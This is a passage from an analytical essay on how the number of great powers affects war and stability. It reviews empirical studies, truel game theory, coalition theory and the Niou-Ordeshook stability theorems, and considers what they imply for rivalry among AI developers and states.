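|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travlos | 1816–2007, 192 years | Number of major powers | Wars begun, deaths, length, nation-months | More powers, more wars |
| Nilsson | 1816–1992, wars | Five measures | Length of war | More poles, longer wars |
| *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* | Pairs of states | Several scholars' schemes | Onset of war | Unipolarity most peaceful, then bipolarity, then multipolarity |
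| Hägerdal and colleagues | United States, before and after 1990 | Bipolar, then unipolar | Military interventions | More frequent after 1990 |

The first three rows favour fewer poles, but the first result is less firm than it looks. When Geller and Travlos tested the number of major powers alone, a larger number raised the frequency of war and had no effect on severity. When they added the leading power's share, the concentration of capabilities and a measure of cooperation, more powers went with fewer battle deaths. A larger share for the leading power went with more deaths, and greater concentration went with fewer wars and fewer deaths. These variables overlap heavily. A coefficient from the combined model describes what happens when one variable changes and the others stay fixed, which has seldom happened in history.

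The results for their measure of cooperation were more robust. It records whether most major powers consult one another in security institutions or congresses, share alliances that are not aimed at another major power, and avoid alliances that are. More cooperation was associated with fewer and less deadly wars, both on its own and in the combined model, and it weakened the effect of a more even spread of power. The caution about nineteenth-century alliances also applies here, because governments that already expect peace find it easier to cooperate.

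The dissertation ranks unipolarity as the most peaceful system, whereas in Monteiro's figures it is the most warlike. Both can be correct, because the dissertation compares pairs of states across the whole system, while Monteiro follows only the great powers, which since 1990 means the United States alone. Hägerdal and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a single dominant power may enter more disputes without the system as a whole becoming more violent.

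### One Cold War

The 192 years in the Geller and Travlos data are far from 192 independent tests, because polarity rarely changes from one year to the next. On Monteiro's classification, it changed only twice in two centuries. The war rate for the bipolar period is also uncertain, because it is based on only three wars. If wars break out independently at a constant rate, three wars in 88 great-power years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.7 to 10 per hundred great-power years. The multipolar rate of 4.2 is well within that range.

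The absence of a third world war is weaker evidence that bipolarity prevents big wars than it seems. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist interviewed in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, put the historical average at one or two very big wars per century. Even if bipolarity has no effect, the chance of no such war in 44 years is 64 per cent at one per century and 41 per cent at two. At two per century, it would take 150 years without such a war, until 2095, for the chance to fall to 5 per cent. This fits Braumoeller's estimate that the peace would have to last another 70 to 75 years before anyone could be confident that the rate had changed. Clauset (2018), who fitted models to the wars of 1823 to 2003, estimated another 100 to 140 years. The postwar peace may last that long, but its bipolar period ended after 44 years, which is too short to show that bipolarity lowered the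 rate.

Another problem is that nuclear weapons arrived with bipolarity, so even a longer Cold War would not have separated their effects. Suppose the number of great-power wars per decade equals a + bB + cN, where B is 1 in a bipolar system and N is 1 in the nuclear age. In the data, both are 0 until 1945 and 1 from 1946 to 1989. If the rate falls from 0.5 to zero, we learn only that b + c = −0.5. Bipolarity may account for the whole decline (b = −0.5, c = 0), or it may have made war more likely while nuclear weapons more than offset the increase (b = 0.2, c = −0.7). Both explanations predict the same number of wars in every year observed, so no statistical technique can distinguish between them.

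Separating the effect of bipolarity from that of nuclear weapons would require a bipolar system without nuclear weapons or a multipolar one with them. The years since 1990 do not help if they were unipolar, because a system with one great power cannot have a war between great powers. The United States and Russia are also an odd pair to generalise from, because they had never fought a war against each other before 1945 either.

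Earlier centuries supply some bipolar cases without nuclear weapons, which the modern data lack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) summarises a 1991 study in which Ted Hopf compared Europe from 1495 to 1521, when it had several great powers, with Europe from 1521 to 1559, when it had two. The frequency of war was about the same. Hopf argued that this was because the relative ease of attack and defence, which he thought mattered more than polarity, had not changed. This is a single comparison of two short periods, but it does not support the idea that two powers are safer.

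Fearon's own evidence shows that war can vary greatly while polarity stays the same. Europe had several great powers both before the French Revolution and after Napoleon, yet wars were more common and on average bloodier from 1648 to 1789 than in the nineteenth century. Fearon suggests that mass armies made defeat more decisive, so a ruler who went to war risked losing the throne, not just a province.

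The long record also makes it harder to attribute the decline in great-power war to nuclear weapons alone. Levy counts only three great-power wars in the twentieth century, well below the long-run average of one per decade. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question*, which builds on Levy's data, finds that such wars in Western Europe were already declining well before 1945, under multipolarity and without nuclear weapons.

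### Copeland's objection

In the 1990s the political scientist Dale Copeland disputed the belief, by then nearly standard, that bipolar systems are safer than multipolar ones. He argued that this belief rested on the Cold War alone, and that earlier bipolar rivalries, such as Sparta and Athens or Rome and Carthage, had ended in major war.

A declining great power that is considering a preventive war must consider whom it would have to fight. At (50, 50) it faces one opponent of its own size, and victory would leave it without a rival. At (25, 25, 25, 25) it may face three times its own strength, and even if the others stay out at first, they can attack it when it is exhausted. As the Stimson Center notes, Copeland therefore expected great powers in a multipolar system to be more wary of starting wars they might lose. Only a state far stronger than each of its rivals would take the risk.

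Defenders of bipolarity can dispute the cases. Wayman, writing a decade earlier, had used the war between Athens and Sparta as an example of *multipolar* power. Athens could not let Corcyra's navy fall into Corinthian hands, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth, so two minor allies drew the leading powers into war. In a truly bipolar system, on this view, the leading powers would have been strong enough to let their allies lose. The reply is fair, but if a system counts as bipolar only when its leading powers can ignore their allies, hardly any remain besides the Cold War, and the defenders are again relying on the one case that Copeland complained about.

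In 1993 Waltz himself conceded that he had been wrong to conflate peace and stability in 1964, and wrote that nuclear weapons give a world of more than two powers much of the simplicity of a bipolar one. If so, the number of nuclear-armed great powers matters much less than he had first argued. Joseph Grieco went further, seeing "very few empirical or logical grounds" for thinking that polarity influences war at all. That is too strong if it includes the size of wars, since Wayman's result and the combined model of Geller and Travlos both link concentrated power to smaller wars.

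### What the counts measure

These studies measure only one of the three goals, peace. They record how often wars begin, how long they last and how many people they kill. They do not measure resource stability, because a list of wars omits cases in which a state gives up a province under threat without fighting. They do not measure system stability either, though Monteiro's list of great powers gives a crude indication of it. Eight states were great powers at some time between 1816 and 1945, and six of them had lost that rank by 1946, one in the First World War and five in the Second. However, most of the six survived as states, and two wars are too few to estimate a rate.

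The historical record gives reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that two AI powers would be safer than three, or three safer than five. The standard list of major powers contains no year with only two or three, and the effects of the one bipolar system on the narrower count cannot be separated from those of nuclear weapons. The years since 1945 are the most relevant, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Great powers have fought each other at most once in that time, in the Korean War if China already counted as a great power, which is too little variation for polarity to explain.

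The studies also include no companies, whose rivalries do not end in battle deaths, and they measure power infrequently. Wayman and the 1972 study measured it every five years, which suits economies that grow by a few per cent a year. If an AI developer's resources doubled every year, they would grow 32-fold between measurements.

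## Three-player duels and strategic triangles

The standard list has no years with three powers, so theories about three actors rest mainly on small games, Cold War diplomacy and a few ancient cases. The simplest game is the *truel*, a duel among three players who each choose whom to shoot at. The players differ in how well they can eliminate one another, and they win no territory or spoils.

### The weakest player misses on purpose

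The truel, a three-person duel, began as a brain teaser in puzzle books of the 1930s and 1940s. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* analyses a 1946 version in which the contestants fire at each other's balloons. The economist Martin Shubik used a truel in 1954 to ask what sort of individual survives when everyone acts alone, and he coined the word in 1964. He thought a weaker country could gain by standing between two stronger ones in conflict. The mathematician Marc Kilgour worked out the general theory in the 1970s, and in 1997 he and the political scientist Steven Brams surveyed the many existing versions.

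Suppose three duellists take turns firing until only one is left. The weakest shot fires first and hits 50 per cent of the time, the second-best fires next and hits 80 per cent of the time, and the best fires last and always hits. Each wants only to be the survivor, and any of them may miss on purpose.

The solution works backward from the point where two players remain and can only shoot at each other. If a player with accuracy x fires first at one with accuracy y, it wins with probability x/(x + y − xy). When the weakest player fires first, it therefore beats the second-best with probability 0.5/0.9, or 56 per cent. It beats the best player with probability 50 per cent, because the best player never misses and so the weakest gets only one shot.

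While all three players are alive, the best shooter aims at the second-best, because it would rather face return fire from the weakest, who hits half the time, than from the second-best, who hits four times in five. The second-best can foresee this, so it fires at the best shooter first. Neither aims at the weakest, who takes the first shot of the game and has three options.

| Weakest player's first move | Best shot survives | Second-best survives | Weakest survives |
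|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| Shoots at the best shot | 5% | 62% | 33% |
| Shoots at the second-best | 55% | 18% | 27% |

If the weakest misses on purpose, the second-best kills the best shot 80 per cent of the time, and the weakest then shoots first in a duel that it wins 56 per cent of the time. Otherwise the best shot kills the second-best, and the weakest gets one shot with a 50 per cent chance of hitting. The weakest therefore wins with probability 0.8 × 0.556 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 54 per cent. Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* derives formulas for any three accuracies, which give the same figures.

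Hitting a rival would hurt the weakest player because the other rival would shoot next, with the weakest as the only target. By waiting, the weakest player lets one rival remove the other and then gets the first shot at the survivor.

### How the rules change the result

Small changes in the rules make a large difference to who survives. The table keeps the same three accuracies. The last two rows are illustrations. The survival chances in the last row add up to 200 per cent because that game always ends with two players alive.

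| Rules | Best shot | Second-best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, weakest first, passing allowed | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| In turn, weakest first, no passing | 5% | 62% | 33% |
| Random order | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| All fire at once | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| In turn, weakest first, one bullet each | 20% | 90% | 90% |

A ban on passing helps the second-best shooter most, because it forces the weakest to fire at the best shooter. If the firing order is random, the weakest no longer gains by waiting, because it is not guaranteed the first shot in the final duel.

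If all three fire simultaneously, each at its more accurate opponent, the second-best shot dies in the first round and the most accurate player survives the other two's shots only 10 per cent of the time. In the end, the weakest player survives in 90 per cent of cases, the most accurate in 5 per cent, and nobody in the remaining 5 per cent. Passing would cut the weakest player's chances to 80 per cent.

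With one bullet each, the weakest player's best move is again to pass. If it shot the best player, the second-best would still have a bullet and only the weakest to fire at. The 90 per cent figures assume that players who are safe still prefer fewer rivals, and that the best shot, if it survives, tosses a coin to choose its target.

The weakest player's advantage also depends on the second-best being dangerous. Suppose the accuracies are 1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the players fire in turn from the weakest up. The weakest then has a 16 per cent chance of survival if it shoots at the best shot on its first turn, and 15 per cent if it holds its fire, but the best shot still wins 65 per cent of the time. Being the strongest is a handicap only when the others are accurate enough to threaten it. Toral and Amengual also averaged over many truels with accuracies drawn at random. When the firing order was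 random, players with perfect aim won most often. When the weakest fired first, the most frequent winners had an accuracy of about 0.57.

### Pacts and ceasefires

The two stronger players would both gain from joining forces against the weakest. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, calculate the odds for every choice of targets in the random-order game. If the two stronger players aim at the weakest and the weakest aims at the best shot, the best shot survives 43 per cent of the time, the second-best 48 and the weakest 9. But the second-best can raise its chances to 54 per cent by aiming at the best shot instead, and the best shot then does better by aiming back. This leaves the best shot with 29 per cent and the second-best with 35, both worse than under the pact. The weakest player's chances rise to 36 per cent because the other two cannot commit to the pact,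 just as the victim in the (40, 35, 25) war survived because its attackers could not trust each other.

A ceasefire among all three is more delicate. If three players who never miss take turns firing and have unlimited bullets, whoever kills an opponent becomes the survivor's only target, so nobody wants to shoot first. Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, call this a paradoxical stalemate in which everyone survives. According to *Truel in the Sun* (2020), the survey by Kilgour and Brams concludes that unlimited ammunition may stabilise cooperation.

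The stalemate breaks down if the players know when the game will end. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study players who never miss and who want first to survive and then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. They show that all three holding fire throughout is never an equilibrium for any fixed number of rounds. In the last round, somebody can shoot without fear of a reply. The others expect this, so the shooting starts earlier.

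They also ask which agreements would hold if the players could coordinate. When all fire simultaneously, no player or pair can guarantee itself anything better than a general ceasefire, because the intended victim can always shoot one of the attackers. When they fire in turn, the first player and an ally can remove the third before it acts, so the ceasefire is no longer secure. Like nuclear deterrence, the ceasefire depends on the victim being able to shoot back.

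Whether the strongest player is at a disadvantage depends on what the players expect of each other, not only on the rules. In *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, the two stronger players move before the weakest, and nobody wins a prize if all three pass in a row. In one equilibrium, the two stronger players both pass, which forces the weakest to fire at one of them, and the best shot has the highest chance of survival. The same rules also allow the usual equilibrium, in which the two stronger players shoot at each other.

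Ferguson lets the players choose their accuracy one after another before a random-order truel. The first chooses 0.5, the second chooses 1 and the third goes just below 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 25, 33 and 42 per cent. The first player could just as easily have chosen perfect accuracy, but the others would then have chosen slightly lower accuracies and both aimed at the first player. This incentive to stay out of the lead disappears if rivals cannot see who is leading or do not respond to it.

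### Which pair forms

In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow asked which two members of a group of three will join forces when the members differ in strength, two of them can combine their strengths, and each wants to control as many of the others as possible. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates the theory mathematically. In this version, one actor controls another if it belongs to a winning coalition and the other does not, or if both belong to it and the first is stronger.

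Caplow distinguished eight orderings of strength, which the table groups by their predictions.

| Strengths of actors 1, 2 and 3 | Situation | Coalition that Caplow expected |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | All equal | Any pair |
| (3, 2, 2) | One leader, weaker than the other two together | 2 and 3 |
| (2, 2, 1) | Two equal leaders | 3 with either leader |
| (4, 3, 2) | All different, and nobody has half | 3 with either 1 or 2 |
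| (3, 2, 1) or (2, 1, 1) | The leader equals the other two together | 1 with either of the others |
| (4, 2, 1) or (3, 1, 1) | The leader outweighs the other two together | None |

The case (4, 3, 2) has the same ordering as (40, 35, 25). Shenoy sets each actor's share of power equal to its share of the control relationships in the group. If actors 2 and 3 combine, actor 2 controls both of the others and actor 3 controls only actor 1, so actor 2 gets two thirds of the power and actor 3 gets one third. If actors 1 and 2 combine, actor 2 is the junior partner and gets only one third, while actor 3 gets nothing. Actor 2 therefore prefers to join actor 3. Actor 3 gets one third with either partner, so the theory does not predict which it will choose.

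In this case the weakest actor is always in the winning coalition. The result differs from the war described earlier, in which actors 1 and 2 attacked actor 3, because Caplow's actors care about their rank within the alliance, not about territory. A middle power that mainly wants more resources may accept a junior role in an alliance.

Shenoy's version reproduces all of Caplow's predictions. It also allows other outcomes in the four orderings where the leader has at least half of the total strength, such as a union of all three actors when their strengths are (3, 2, 1). These do not occur if bargaining starts with three separate actors.

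### The 9-6-3 problem

In a 1998 study of tripolar systems, the political scientist Randall Schweller asked what happens to the winners afterwards, which Caplow had not done. The political scientist Dylan Motin retells Schweller's example of three powers with 9, 6 and 3 points in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*. Any two can attack the third and divide its points roughly in proportion to their own strength.

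| Attackers | Victim | Result | Larger survivor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | (11, 7, 0) | 61% |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | (13, 0, 5) | 72% |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | (0, 12, 6) | 67% |

If actor 3, the weakest, joins the strongest actor, it gains 2 points and is left alone with a neighbour 2.6 times its size. If it joins actor 2 instead, it gains 3 points and its remaining neighbour is only twice its size. Schweller therefore advises the weakest actor to balance against the strongest rather than bandwagon with it.

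Actors 2 and 3 together have 9 points, the same as actor 1, so they cannot defeat it if only the larger side wins. Caplow's table predicts an alliance with actor 1 instead, because a pair that can only block the leader controls nobody. Even if actors 2 and 3 did defeat actor 1, actor 3 would not be safe, because actor 2 would then be predominant.

A better reason for actor 3 to side with actor 2 is that together they can hold actor 1 to a draw, so all three survive at (9, 6, 3). The disagreement arises because Caplow's actors take whatever control they can get now, while an actor that looks one war ahead sees that its partner will be its next enemy.

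Schweller was still pessimistic about three powers. If they are equally strong, any friendship between two of them threatens the survival of the third, which has no other potential ally. Wagner's 1986 model supports a more optimistic view, because the third actor has good reason to rescue the victim of an attack.

### The strategic triangle

Diplomacy among three powers usually takes place without a war to eliminate one of them. Dittmer (1981), in *The Strategic Triangle*, studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Three states form such a triangle if each recognises the importance of all three and the relationship between any two depends on their relations with the third. Dittmer describes three patterns:

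- In a *ménage à trois*, all three are on good terms.
- In a *romantic triangle*, one state, the *pivot*, is on good terms with two "suitors" who are hostile to each other.
- In a *stable marriage*, two states are on good terms and both are hostile to the third.

A simple scoring rule can illustrate the pivot's advantage. A state gains one point for each good relationship it has and loses one for each bad one. It gains another point if the other two states are hostile to each other, since they may compete for its favour, and loses one if they are friends, since they may combine against it.

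| Pattern | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ménage à trois | 1 each | 3 |
| Romantic triangle | Pivot 3, each suitor −1 | 1 |
| Stable marriage | Each partner 1, outsider −3 | −1 |

The pivot has the best position, and it has leverage because it could break with either suitor. The rejected suitor would become the outsider and drop from −1 to −3, so both suitors have reason to offer concessions. The three players' combined score is highest in the ménage à trois, but the pivot would lose two points if its suitors made peace, which gives it an interest in prolonging their quarrel. The suitors would each gain two points by reconciling, so the pivot's position lasts only while they have other reasons to be enemies.

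In the 1950s the Soviet Union and China were allies and the United States was the outsider. Then the alliance broke down, and in the spring of 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. Dittmer quotes the scholar Coral Bell's account, in which Soviet officials hinted at a preventive war against China, perhaps including nuclear strikes, and apparently sounded out the United States about it. American officials rebuffed them and let the Chinese government know. By 1972, when President Nixon visited both Beijing and Moscow, the United States had become the pivot.

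By the end of the decade, American relations with Moscow were deteriorating and the triangle was moving towards a marriage of the United States and China. Dittmer notes that after the United States lost its listening posts near the Caspian Sea in the Iranian revolution, Deng Xiaoping suggested that it could monitor Soviet missile tests from China. According to Dittmer, states try to preserve a favourable pattern with a treaty or a shared ideology, and crises then test whether the commitment holds. The Soviet–Chinese alliance had both a treaty and a shared ideology, but the commitment did not hold.

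The case also fits Caplow's prediction that the weakest of three unequal powers will side with either of the others. China sided first with the Soviet Union and later with the United States. But because the theory allows either pairing, it cannot explain why China switched. Fear of a Soviet attack seems a better explanation than the ranking of the three powers, which had not changed. The United States, the pivot in the 1970s, was also the strongest of the three, so a strong power can benefit from standing between two enemies as well.

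### Three ancient systems

Motin distinguishes such triangles, which can form among any three states, from tripolar systems. He excludes the Cold War triangle because China lacked a nuclear force that could reliably survive a first strike. He also rejects Schweller's main case, the system of Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States before and during the Second World War, because France was still a leading military power in 1940. He instead studies three ancient systems that each had three great powers but differed in geography, culture and military technique.

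Motin compares them by counting *central wars*, intense wars that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. Records of smaller ancient wars are too patchy to use.

| System | Years | Powers, strongest first at the start | Central wars | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | 281–202 BC | Egypt, Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 4 | Egypt collapsed and Rome intervened |
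| Three Kingdoms, China | AD 214–264 | Wei, Shu, Wu | 3 | Wei conquered Shu |
| Northern and Southern Dynasties, China | AD 535–577 | Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei | 2 | Western Wei's successor conquered Eastern Wei's |

That makes nine central wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. In earlier work, Motin found one every 39 years in multipolar systems and one every 35 in bipolar ones. He concludes that tripolarity is far more violent than either.

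The weaker two powers usually opposed the strongest, as Schweller's example suggests they should. Shu and Wu were allies for most of their existence, though Wu had earlier declared allegiance to Wei so that it could concentrate on fighting Shu. In the sixth century the weaker two never allied openly. Four times, a power began to collapse and the others rushed to seize its land.

Unexpectedly, the second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, while the strongest started two and the weakest started none. Motin suggests that the second power has the most to gain from bringing down the leader, and can expect the weakest not to help the leader because it fears being left alone with the leader afterward. In the truel, too, the second-best shooter fires at the best one while the weakest waits.

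The count of wars is less reliable than these patterns. If central wars broke out independently at the multipolar rate, the probability of nine or more in 174 years would be about 4 per cent, which is suggestive. But Motin notes that fighting in the Three Kingdoms was so constant that the whole period could be counted as a single war. That would reduce the total to seven, and the probability of seven or more is 16 per cent. The comparison is also between ancient and modern wars, and the frequency of war has varied for many reasons besides polarity.

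All three systems also grew out of broken empires that their rulers wanted to restore. The rulers of the three Hellenistic kingdoms hoped to rebuild Alexander's empire, and the Chinese states fought to reunify China. That shared ambition could explain the frequent wars of survival at least as well as the number of powers can. Although the design compares cases that differ in most respects, it does not control for this similarity.

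Strength was also less evenly divided than the word "tripolar" suggests. By Motin's figures, Wei had about 70 per cent of the population of the Three Kingdoms and roughly 60 per cent of the soldiers. Its rivals still survived for half a century behind mountains and the Yangzi River, partly because Wei was politically unstable and had long borders to guard. A model in which the larger side always wins would have predicted that they would fall much sooner.

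### What carries over to three AI powers

Whether the results of Shubik, Caplow, Dittmer and Schweller apply to three AI developers or states depends on how well the models' assumptions fit, since none of the four was writing about AI. The truel has the most demanding assumptions: each shot has one target, a hit removes that target permanently, and firing uses up the shooter's turn.

Ordinary competition in AI differs from a three-player duel. A company that trains a better model takes customers from all its rivals at once and becomes stronger itself. It has no reason to hold back in the hope that the other two will destroy each other, because their competition may make them both stronger. The paradox of the surviving weakling therefore does not mean that a trailing developer is safe.

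Sabotage comes closer to a shot in a duel, because a cyberattack on a training run or a strike on a data centre has a particular target and risks retaliation. But it rarely eliminates the target, since a developer with backups and money can start again, and the attacker then still faces an enemy. Restrictions on chip exports are also targeted and can slow a rival for years, but the rival can keep competing and has a stronger reason to make its own chips. Only seizing or destroying most of a rival's computing capacity, or closing the rival by government order, would resemble a hit.

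The counterpart of holding fire is not sabotaging anyone while two stronger rivals are fighting. A pause in development is a poor analogy, because a player in a truel keeps its accuracy while it waits, whereas a developer that pauses falls behind. Suppose that in the first worked example, the weakest player's accuracy drops below 0.5 if it passes but stays at 0.5 if it fires at the most accurate player. Passing is then the better choice only if its accuracy stays above about 0.29. Waiting therefore benefits a weak actor only if its rivals' fight is short enough that it loses no more than about two fifths of its ability to act.

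The other theories can apply without a final attack. A chipmaker that supplies two rival developers is much like Dittmer's pivot. Each developer fears that the other will get priority, and the supplier gains from their rivalry as long as neither can make its own chips. Caplow's theory applies where partners can pool their strength and the stronger one takes charge, as in a merger. A middle-sized developer then has a reason to prefer a smaller partner to a larger one. Schweller's arithmetic is harder to apply to AI because it assumes that what one victor takes is lost to the other, while two thieves can each hold a complete copy of the same model.

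The weakest actor's chances also depend on whether the actors are companies or states. In the random-order truel, the weakest player survives because the two stronger players cannot enforce a pact against it. Two companies in the same country can make such a pact binding by contract, or merge, and then only competition law protects the third. A pact between two rival states is as fragile as one in the truel.

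A ceasefire among three AI powers would depend heavily on how they expect the contest to end. In an open-ended rivalry, whoever strikes first still has to face the remaining rival. If the powers believe that one of them will soon build a system that decides the contest, they face something like a known last round. The results of Bossert and colleagues suggest that restraint would then fail before that round arrives, unless the powers could coordinate a ceasefire and each could still strike back after an attack.

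## Niou and Ordeshook, 1986: which actors can be eliminated

A player who hits a rival in a truel gains only that rival's removal, but a state that defeats a neighbour usually also takes land, people and industry, which make it stronger in the next war. In the 1986 model by the political scientists Niou and Ordeshook, resources pass from the loser to the winners, and every actor considers what the winners will do next. Niou and Ordeshook derived exact conditions under which an actor is safe from elimination, for any number of actors.

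### Why the majority does not take everything

The political scientist William Riker applied coalition theory to politics in 1962. *Geography, balancers, and central powers* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) describes how he treated international systems as constant-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses and any coalition with a majority of resources wins. The winners of such a game have no reason to leave the losers anything.

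At (40, 35, 25), for example, actors 1 and 2 can divide everything between them as (52, 48, 0). Actor 3 can only try to outbid actor 1 by offering actor 2 a better deal, such as (0, 55, 45). Actor 1 can then win over actor 3 with (45, 0, 55), and actor 2 can win back actor 1 with the original division, (52, 48, 0). Game theorists say this game has an empty core, meaning that some majority can improve on every possible division. The theory predicts that a majority will take a minority's resources, but not which majority. Riker concluded that in politics "fundamental instability seems inherent and ineradicable", a line that heads another chapter of the same book, *Resource stability and the balance of power*.

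All these offers depend on allies keeping their word. But at (52, 48, 0) actor 1 is predominant and can then eliminate actor 2. Wagner identified this as the flaw in Riker's argument, which tacitly assumes that someone enforces coalition agreements. Without enforcement, actor 2 should refuse (52, 48, 0), and actor 1 should refuse (45, 0, 55) for the same reason. If only two actors survive, an even split is the only division both can accept. In a larger system, no actor that expects to survive will help another gain more than half of all resources.

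Victorious allies often fight each other later. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* counts 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later went to war with each other. Some of those wars may not have resulted from the earlier victory, but the figure makes an ally's fear of being attacked next look reasonable.

### The assumptions

The model uses the simplified contest described at the start, in which actors compete for one divisible resource, the larger side always wins, and every actor knows the others' strength and aims. It also assumes that the total amount of the resource is fixed, that actors can transfer it without loss, and that fighting uses up none of it.

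Each actor puts its survival first, and only then tries to gain as much as it can. It would turn down a 99 per cent chance of doubling its resources if the remaining 1 per cent meant elimination. Actors never face such a gamble in the model, because nothing in it happens by chance.

Finally, actors look ahead. Before joining an attack or an alliance, each works out what position it will be in afterwards and what the others could then do to it. Niou and Ordeshook call this their critical assumption. It is the main difference between their model and Riker's, in which coalitions also fight over a fixed total and win by majority.

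### Threats and counterthreats

A *threat* is a plan by a winning coalition to redivide resources at someone else's expense. A *counterthreat* is a rival plan that a threatened actor offers to a different winning coalition. A winning coalition holds more than half of all resources, so any two must share at least one member. A counterthreat therefore always works by drawing at least one member out of the attacking coalition.

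A counterthreat is *viable* if the actors it depends on do at least as well as under the original threat and it does not expose the threatened actor to elimination in the next round. An actor that always has a viable counterthreat is safe.

Five actors at (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) can illustrate this. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. Suppose that actors 1, 2 and 3, with 220 units between them, threaten to divide actor 5's resources and move to (135, 65, 60, 40, 0). Actor 5 cannot defend itself, but it can give 30 of its 40 units to actor 1:

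| | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 4 | Actor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| If the attack succeeds | 135 | 65 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| After actor 5's transfer | 150 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Actor 1 gains 30 units instead of 15. Actors 2, 3 and 4 together have only 140 units, too few to stop a transfer between actors 1 and 5, which have 160. They could offer actor 1 a larger share of the spoils, but never enough to take it past 150, because it could then eliminate them all. Actor 5 can therefore match the best offer anyone else can safely make, and actor 1 prefers the transfer if it would lose anything by fighting.

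As at (50, 35, 15) in the earlier three-actor example, nobody will now help actor 1 get more, so actor 5 survives with 10 units. Actor 5's gift came from its own resources and took nothing from the other actors. If it had instead proposed that it and actor 1 take the 30 units from the others, they would have responded with offers of their own.

Wagner objected that the transfer works only if the other attackers cannot respond before it is complete. If they can, they would rather join actor 5 against actor 1 than let actor 1 reach half of the total resources. In the example, actors 2 to 5 have 180 units against actor 1's 120, so actor 5 might keep much more than 10. Actor 5 survives either way, but how much it keeps depends on how quickly resources can be transferred.

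### The two theorems

By the first theorem, which concerns survival, a system is stable if and only if every actor is essential, meaning that each belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition.

An essential actor is safe because it belongs to a minimal winning coalition. If any one member left that coalition, the remaining members would hold at most half of all resources, so that member and the outsiders hold at least half between them. The coalition can therefore raise one of its members to exactly half by taking resources only from outsiders, at no loss to the other members. The threatened actor can always propose such a plan, and the member that would reach half cannot safely get more from anyone else.

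An inessential actor cannot make a comparable offer. Any winning coalition that includes it would also win without it, so the others can leave it out and divide its resources. They can also choose a division that leaves each of them safe. At (80, 80, 60, 40), for example, the first three can move to (90, 90, 80, 0), where no actor has more than half of the 260 units. Even if actor 4 gave all 40 of its units to actor 1, actor 1 would have only 120, short of the 130 (half the total) that would make the gift decisive.

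The second theorem is that *the division of resources is safe from forced change if and only if one actor holds half the total*. If actor 1 has half, the others cannot defeat it even together, so every winning coalition must include it. Actor 1 will join an attack only if it gains something, but any gain would make it predominant, so no ally will agree.

If the largest actor has less than half of the resources, some coalition can always raise one of its members to half by taking from an outsider. An actor with more than half can take whatever it likes.

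*Resource stability and the balance of power* treats these as two parts of one game, the first about sovereignty and the second about wealth, and warns that a dispute in the second part can lead to conflict. The second theorem implies that once an actor makes a credible threat, the system tends to settle with one actor holding as much as all its rivals together. This is an odd result, because statesmen who spoke of a balance usually meant several powers of similar strength. Five equal actors are all safe from elimination, but any three of them can force the other two to give something up.

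### From two actors to five

It is enough to check whether the weakest actor is essential. If it is, every stronger actor is too, because a stronger actor can take its place in any coalition that needs it.

**Two actors** both survive only if they are exactly equal, since otherwise the stronger wins by itself and the weaker is inessential.

**Three actors** all survive whenever none has more than half of the resources. Even at (49, 49, 2) all three are essential, because the third actor decides which of the others wins. All three are also essential at (50, 30, 20), because actor 1 can't win without one of the others.

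**Four actors** must meet a further condition, which we can derive from the first theorem. Number them from strongest to weakest and suppose that actor 1 has less than half of the total, R. Actors 2, 3 and 4 then have a majority together. Their coalition is minimal if it loses that majority whenever a member leaves, and the departure of actor 4 weakens it least. Actors 2 and 3 must therefore have at most half between them:

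r₂ + r₃ ≤ R/2, which is the same as r₁ + r₄ ≥ r₂ + r₃.

The largest and smallest actors together must have at least as many resources as the middle two. If they have fewer, any two of the top three can win without actor 4, and actor 4 cannot form a majority with only one of them. The condition always holds when actor 1 has exactly half the resources.

At (120, 80, 60, 40), actors 1 and 4 together have 160 units and actors 2 and 3 have 140, so all four survive. If actor 1 loses 40 units, the distribution becomes (80, 80, 60, 40). Actors 1 and 4 then have 120 against 140, so the others can eliminate actor 4. Weakening the strongest actor leaves the weakest defenceless, because actors 2 and 3 no longer need its help against actor 1.

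The condition allows equality, as the four-actor example (40, 30, 20, 10) from the start illustrates. Actor 4 would have to give up all 10 units to bring actor 1 to half the total, so a gift cannot save it. But it can propose an attack on actor 1 that leads to (10, 50, 30, 10). Actor 2 would gain 20 units and actor 3 would gain 10, more than either could get by dividing up actor 4.

**Five actors** can be safe or unsafe at almost any level of inequality. (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) is stable, since actors 2 to 5 have 180 units together and would drop to 150 or less if they lost any one member. (120, 55, 50, 50, 25) has the same total and the same leader, but actors 2 to 4 have 155 units together and do not need actor 5. Actor 5 also could not save itself by giving its 25 units to actor 1, because that would bring actor 1 only to 145.

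The three systems that illustrated polarity at the start give a surprising result when tested in this way.

| Resources | Polarity | A minimal winning coalition with the weakest actor | System stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 40, 5, 5, 5) | Bipolar | Actors 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 55 | Yes |
| (30, 28, 26, 8, 8) | Tripolar | None | No |
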